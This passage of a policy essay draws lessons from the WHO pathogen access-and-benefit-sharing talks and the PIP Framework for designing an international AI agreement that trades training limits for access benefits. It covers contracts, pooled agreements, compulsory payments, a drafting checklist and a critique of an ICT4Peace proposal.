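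The main dispute is over the terms for using the samples and data. Suppose a laboratory in Country P finds a new virus and uploads its sequence. Developing countries want each user to register and sign a standard contract with the WHO, which would commit a company to share any vaccine it made from the sequence. According to Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*, developed countries have resisted compulsory contracts and pressed for rapid sharing, in some versions with anonymous users. The WHO can't enforce a contract against someone it can't identify, so allowing anonymous access would also largely settle the dispute over contracts.

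Developing countries fear that they would hand over their data and have no enforceable claim to the vaccines. They have recent experience of unequal access. By March 2021, developed countries, with 16% of the world's population, had pre-ordered about 70% of that year's COVID-19 vaccine supply. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean states, wanted to avoid improvised negotiations during a pandemic. Pakistan, speaking for the eastern Mediterranean countries, rejected voluntary contributions as a substitute for contracts.

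Developed countries argue that making scientists register and accept a contract before opening a file delays their work, which matters in an outbreak. The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, also objects to treating the annex as a transaction. Indonesia replied that there is "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to".

The disagreement has spread to countries' duties to report and share pathogens. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a proposal that countries notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The EU wants to prevent countries from withholding notice on the grounds that a pathogen poses no active risk. Other countries want to assess the risk first, since they might find a new virus in remote wildlife that poses no immediate danger to people. One delegate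 said that developing countries could not accept a duty to share while developed countries refused contracts and early benefits. Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network, which campaigns on the developing countries' side, but the delegate's reasoning is plausible.

Postponing the annex let governments announce an agreement in 2025, but the agreement still bound nobody eighteen months later. The same delay would do more damage to an AI agreement because its technical limits would go out of date. If an agreement fixed its training limits in May 2025 and its benefits in May 2027, the trend Scher and colleagues cite implies that developers would by then get about nine times as much capability per operation as the drafters had assumed.

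The lesson holds for states that would refuse to sign without benefits. It does not justify holding up an urgent halt between the United States and China while other countries argue over data centres. Those two could apply the limits provisionally, and a clause might read:

> This Agreement enters into force when the parties have adopted the Schedule of Benefits, which lists each supplier, amount and delivery date. Until then, the states listed in Annex A shall apply the training limits to themselves for up to 18 months.

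The time limit would give the frontier states a reason to finish the schedule. The risk is that their own restraint would lapse if they failed.

### Bind the companies that hold the benefit

Governments negotiate health treaties, but companies make the vaccines. The PIP Framework therefore requires a vaccine company outside the WHO's laboratory network to sign a standard contract with the WHO before it can receive flu viruses with pandemic potential.

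Makers of vaccines or antiviral drugs choose at least two commitments from a list of six. They can donate part of their pandemic vaccine production to the WHO, reserve part of it at affordable prices, donate or reserve antiviral drugs in the same way, or license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries on one of two sets of terms. The standard share of vaccine is 10%, but the parties can negotiate a share between 5% and 20%.

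The share applies to production as it happens. If a company that has promised 10% makes 50 million doses a month in a pandemic, the WHO is due 5 million that month, while paying customers are receiving theirs. A promise of 10% of a year's output would let the company serve those customers first.

By the WHO's estimates, contracts with more than a dozen manufacturers would give it over 400 million doses of pandemic vaccine. These contracts are untested because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. In that pandemic, before the Framework existed, the WHO had to ask for donations after the virus had started to spread. It sent about 78 million doses to 77 countries, but deliveries began only in 2010, when the worst had passed in many places.

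The Pandemic Agreement extends the approach to other diseases. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their real-time production available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation. The contracts for this still have to be defined in the annex.

A contract with a company can't stop that company's government from interfering. In 2009, for example, Australia required its vaccine manufacturer to meet domestic needs before exporting. The PIP contracts also depend on companies needing samples from the network, and a company that can build the virus from a published sequence may not need them.

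Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, makes a broader version of this objection for Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns for access to medicines. He argues that tying benefits to access gives unreliable leverage, because companies can find the same pathogen elsewhere and countries do not share it exclusively. He would impose the obligations when a manufacturer seeks authorisation for a pandemic product or sells it, because governments control both steps. Nobody would then have to prove which sample the company had used.

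Love's solution suits AI better than the original PIP arrangement does. A treaty binds states, but the companies that run the strongest models control hosted access to them. An AI developer doesn't need a virus from Country P, so it has no reason to sign a contract with that country. The developer's own government can give it a reason to sign by withholding permission for a large training run, or an export licence, until it does. The lesson therefore holds if a government controls something the company needs and is willing to withhold it.

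The PIP idea of reserving a share of production also carries over. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's data centres can answer 2 billion requests a day and the contract reserves 5% for signatories. The signatories would share 100 million requests a day, and twice that if the developer doubled its capacity. A fixed number of requests would meet less of their demand as people found more uses for AI. Reserved capacity would also remain available if training stopped, because the data centres could keep running existing models.

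A possible clause is:

> A party may license a training run above the notification limit only if the developer has signed the Standard Access Contract and reserved at least 5% of its serving capacity for recipients. The licensing party shall not interrupt that service unless the inspection body has found a breach.

The second sentence addresses the Australian problem. Recipients would have good reason to insist on that sentence after the American directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026.

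### Use one pooled contract for small claims

Companies have probably spent more on complying with national ABS laws than those laws have raised, partly because they need so many separate deals. If eight AI developers each negotiated with 120 countries, they would need 960 contracts. If each developer and each country signed with a central body instead, they would need 128. At a hypothetical $100,000 per contract, the total cost would fall from $96 million to $12.8 million.

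The PIP Framework already works this way on the company side, since a vaccine maker deals with the WHO rather than with each country that has supplied a virus. The Plant Treaty's standard contract does the same for crop breeders.

Pooling takes control away from individual countries, and the African Group's "federated" model for the PABS annex is an attempt to recover some of it. As UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post* describes it, states or regions would keep control of pathogen materials and data. A manufacturer would sign an access agreement with the country or regional hub and a benefit-sharing agreement with the WHO. With a single African hub, each company would sign two contracts to use African data, but the number could pass 50 if each country insisted on its own.

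An AI bargain could deliver its benefits through regional hubs. A central body would contract with suppliers, and the hubs would decide which languages, hospitals or universities got computing time. Countries would keep a say over these allocations, the part they know best, without each having to bargain with OpenAI or Google.

Pooling works when recipients need roughly the same thing and no single claim is large enough to justify separate talks. Near-frontier states would need the larger payment for halting a programme as well, so the agreement needs two schedules:

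> The Body shall supply the benefits in Schedule 1 to every recipient on standard terms. Schedule 2 lists additional payments to states that halted a programme registered before [date].

### Make the payments compulsory

The Cali Fund had received about $10,600 by November 2026, because companies can have the benefit whether or not they pay. The PIP Framework has raised far more from companies. Manufacturers that use the WHO's flu network owe a yearly partnership contribution, set at half the network's running costs, or $28 million. They have paid well over $200 million since 2012.

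The flu contribution is easier to collect because the total is fixed and modest, the companies that owe it are a small, known group, and all of them depend on the network to tell them which strains to put in their vaccines. The Cali Fund has none of these advantages. The difference depends more on whether companies would lose something by not paying than on how generous they are.

AI developers would be an equally small group, but they would lose nothing by ignoring an international fund unless their governments made them pay. Governments might not pay either. UN members can lose their vote in the General Assembly if they owe two years' dues, and many still pay late. Advance deposits would therefore protect recipients better than a penalty for arrears:

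> Each supplier state shall pay its assessed contribution by 1 January and keep one further year's contribution on deposit. The Body shall draw on the deposit once a payment is 60 days late.

A supplier state could tax its AI companies to recover the money, but the state itself would still be liable to recipients. If the companies were liable instead, recipients would have to pursue them in foreign courts.

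### Include the training and infrastructure

ABS covers training and technology transfer as well as money. Most of the PIP contribution pays for preparedness, such as better laboratories and disease monitoring, because a country that can't detect an outbreak or distribute vaccines gains little from a right to them.

The same is true of AI. Dennis and colleagues point out that people need computing hardware and reliable internet to use it. Stauffacher adds that about a third of humanity is still offline and that donated hardware is useless without power, connectivity and engineers. Suppose hosted access would be worth $90 million a year to Country P's health service if every clinic had a usable connection. If only a third of them did, it would be worth about $30 million.

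Language is another limit. Developers train large models mostly on English, Chinese and a few other well-documented languages, so a model may work worst in clinics whose patients speak a language with few written texts. A supplier that delivers the promised account but never pays for local data or adaptation will have kept its promise without helping much.

Trained people may also leave. Stauffacher recommends research grants that people can hold in their home countries and regional centres with guaranteed computing time, because short workshops do not give an engineer a reason to stay. Some courses, though, such as one in running a training job across 10,000 chips, would prepare a state for the activity it had promised to avoid. Teaching people to adapt a small model for medical records carries little danger.

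Near-frontier states already have electricity, engineers and fast internet, so this lesson matters mainly for poorer signatories. For them a clause might read:

> The supplier's duty is complete when the recipient's named institutions can use the service. The benefit includes the cost of connections, electricity supply, language data and staff training.

### Royalties, ownership and tracing

Royalties can't measure the compensation for a state's forbearance, because forbearance produces no sales. The state's own loss and the danger its forbearance removes are better starting points for setting the price.

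A state that holds back also can't base its claim on ownership, because it has accepted a limit on its conduct and owns nothing that the other side uses. Drafters should leave out the ABS phrase "benefits arising from", since readers would look for a product that the benefits came from.

PABS negotiators still intend to trace the use of samples and sequences, and Ramakrishnan reports growing agreement that each one should carry a permanent identifier. Love thinks tracing use may be technically impractical and trusts sales records more. An AI treaty might also put identifiers on chips, but only to help inspectors keep track of them. The inspectors would not need to know which customer earned money from which chip.

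Tracing remains useful for separate payments for data. If Country P has licensed its archives to an AI developer, a record of which models the developer trained on them would help the country collect its payments, and the nonproliferation inspectors could ignore that record.

### A checklist for a draft bargain

These questions put the comparison with ABS into a form that a drafter can use.

1. What exactly does each state promise not to do, and which states could otherwise do it?
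2. Do the benefits depend on that promise, and does the text keep payments for data or other inputs separate?
3. Do the benefits and duties start together?
4. Who controls each benefit, and has that company or government signed?
5. Can the supplier withhold the benefit from outsiders and stop it after a breach?
6. Who has to pay, and what happens if the money is late?
7. What can inspectors count, and would they find a breach before it was complete?
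8. Who checks that the benefits arrive?
9. Does the offer cover the loss of the states whose restraint matters most?
10. Can the recipient use the benefit with the power, connections and staff it has?
11. How do the limits and payments change as AI becomes cheaper to build, and how can a state leave?

Stauffacher's proposal for ICT4Peace is a good test because it links safety duties to access and covers many of these points. It is a policy paper, so the gaps below are for negotiators to fill and do not count against the idea.

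| ICT4Peace recommendation | Checklist questions it helps to answer | What a drafter would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate binding rules for systems above a compute-and-capability threshold | 1, 7 | The forbidden acts, inspections and penalties |
| Give the UN scientific panel regular reviews of the threshold | 11 | Who decides on its advice, and an emergency procedure |
| Start shared testing and incident reports now | None directly | Nothing, as long as these stay voluntary |
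| Link risk duties and access in one bargain | 2, 3 | Amounts, dates, suppliers and a joint start |
| Fund open models and regional computing | 10 | A benefit that non-signatories do not get |
| Finance energy, connectivity, compute and skills together | 10 | A committed payer and checks on delivery |
| Invest in keeping talent and building governance capacity | 10 | Money for small states' inspection costs |

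The threshold is the most detailed part of the binding rules. Stauffacher suggests 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, 100 to 1,000 times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Inspectors would find breaches much more easily at this higher threshold, because even 10,000 H100s would need about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

The high threshold also exempts more models. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁶ today would take about 10²⁵ in two years and fall outside the rules. Stauffacher wants regular reviews for this reason. He also warns that more capable models are starting to run on users' own devices, which weakens any system that monitors large data centres.

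His capability test, which covers models that show abilities "well beyond the prior state of the art", has a less obvious weakness. Read literally, it would catch the first country to build a dangerous system but miss a second country that built an equal one a year later, because the first system would by then be the state of the art. Nonproliferation agreements exist largely to stop later countries like the second. The test also can't prevent training, because it applies only after a model has shown these abilities. Drafters could define the capability by a fixed list of dangerous tasks and use the compute threshold alone to determine which training runs need permission.

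Stauffacher says more about which systems the rules would cover than about what developers would have to do. Duties to test a model or guard its weights and a ban on training it would impose very different burdens, so nobody could answer question 9 until negotiators had chosen among them. Few states would lose much from a testing duty, so the access offered in return could be modest, but France or Japan might want far more than help with open models in exchange for accepting a ban.

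The recommendation to link duties and access follows the best lesson from the PABS talks, but an agreement could mention the link in its preamble without putting it into practice. Drafters could give the link effect by applying the binding rules immediately to states that host frontier developers, and to recipients only after the first deliveries arrive. This would fit Stauffacher's demand that access be "real, funded, and early".

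Open models avoid the problem of company contracts, because a government can fund one and publish it. Stauffacher's example is Apertus, which two Swiss universities released with its weights, data and training methods. Non-signatories could download Apertus too, so the benefit that depends on signing would have to be time at the regional computing centres, whose managers could reserve it for signatories.

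Stauffacher looks for money from development banks and the next replenishment of IDA, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, to which donor governments contribute every few years. IDA has a much better record than the Cali Fund, and his bundled packages would avoid the mistake of delivering computers without electricity. But donors decide how much to give, and AI projects would compete with schools and clinics for the same money. A recipient's AI money could rise while its health money fell by the same amount, so that it was paid for its signature out of its own aid. The treaty should therefore require that the benefits be additional to existing aid and name someone to check.
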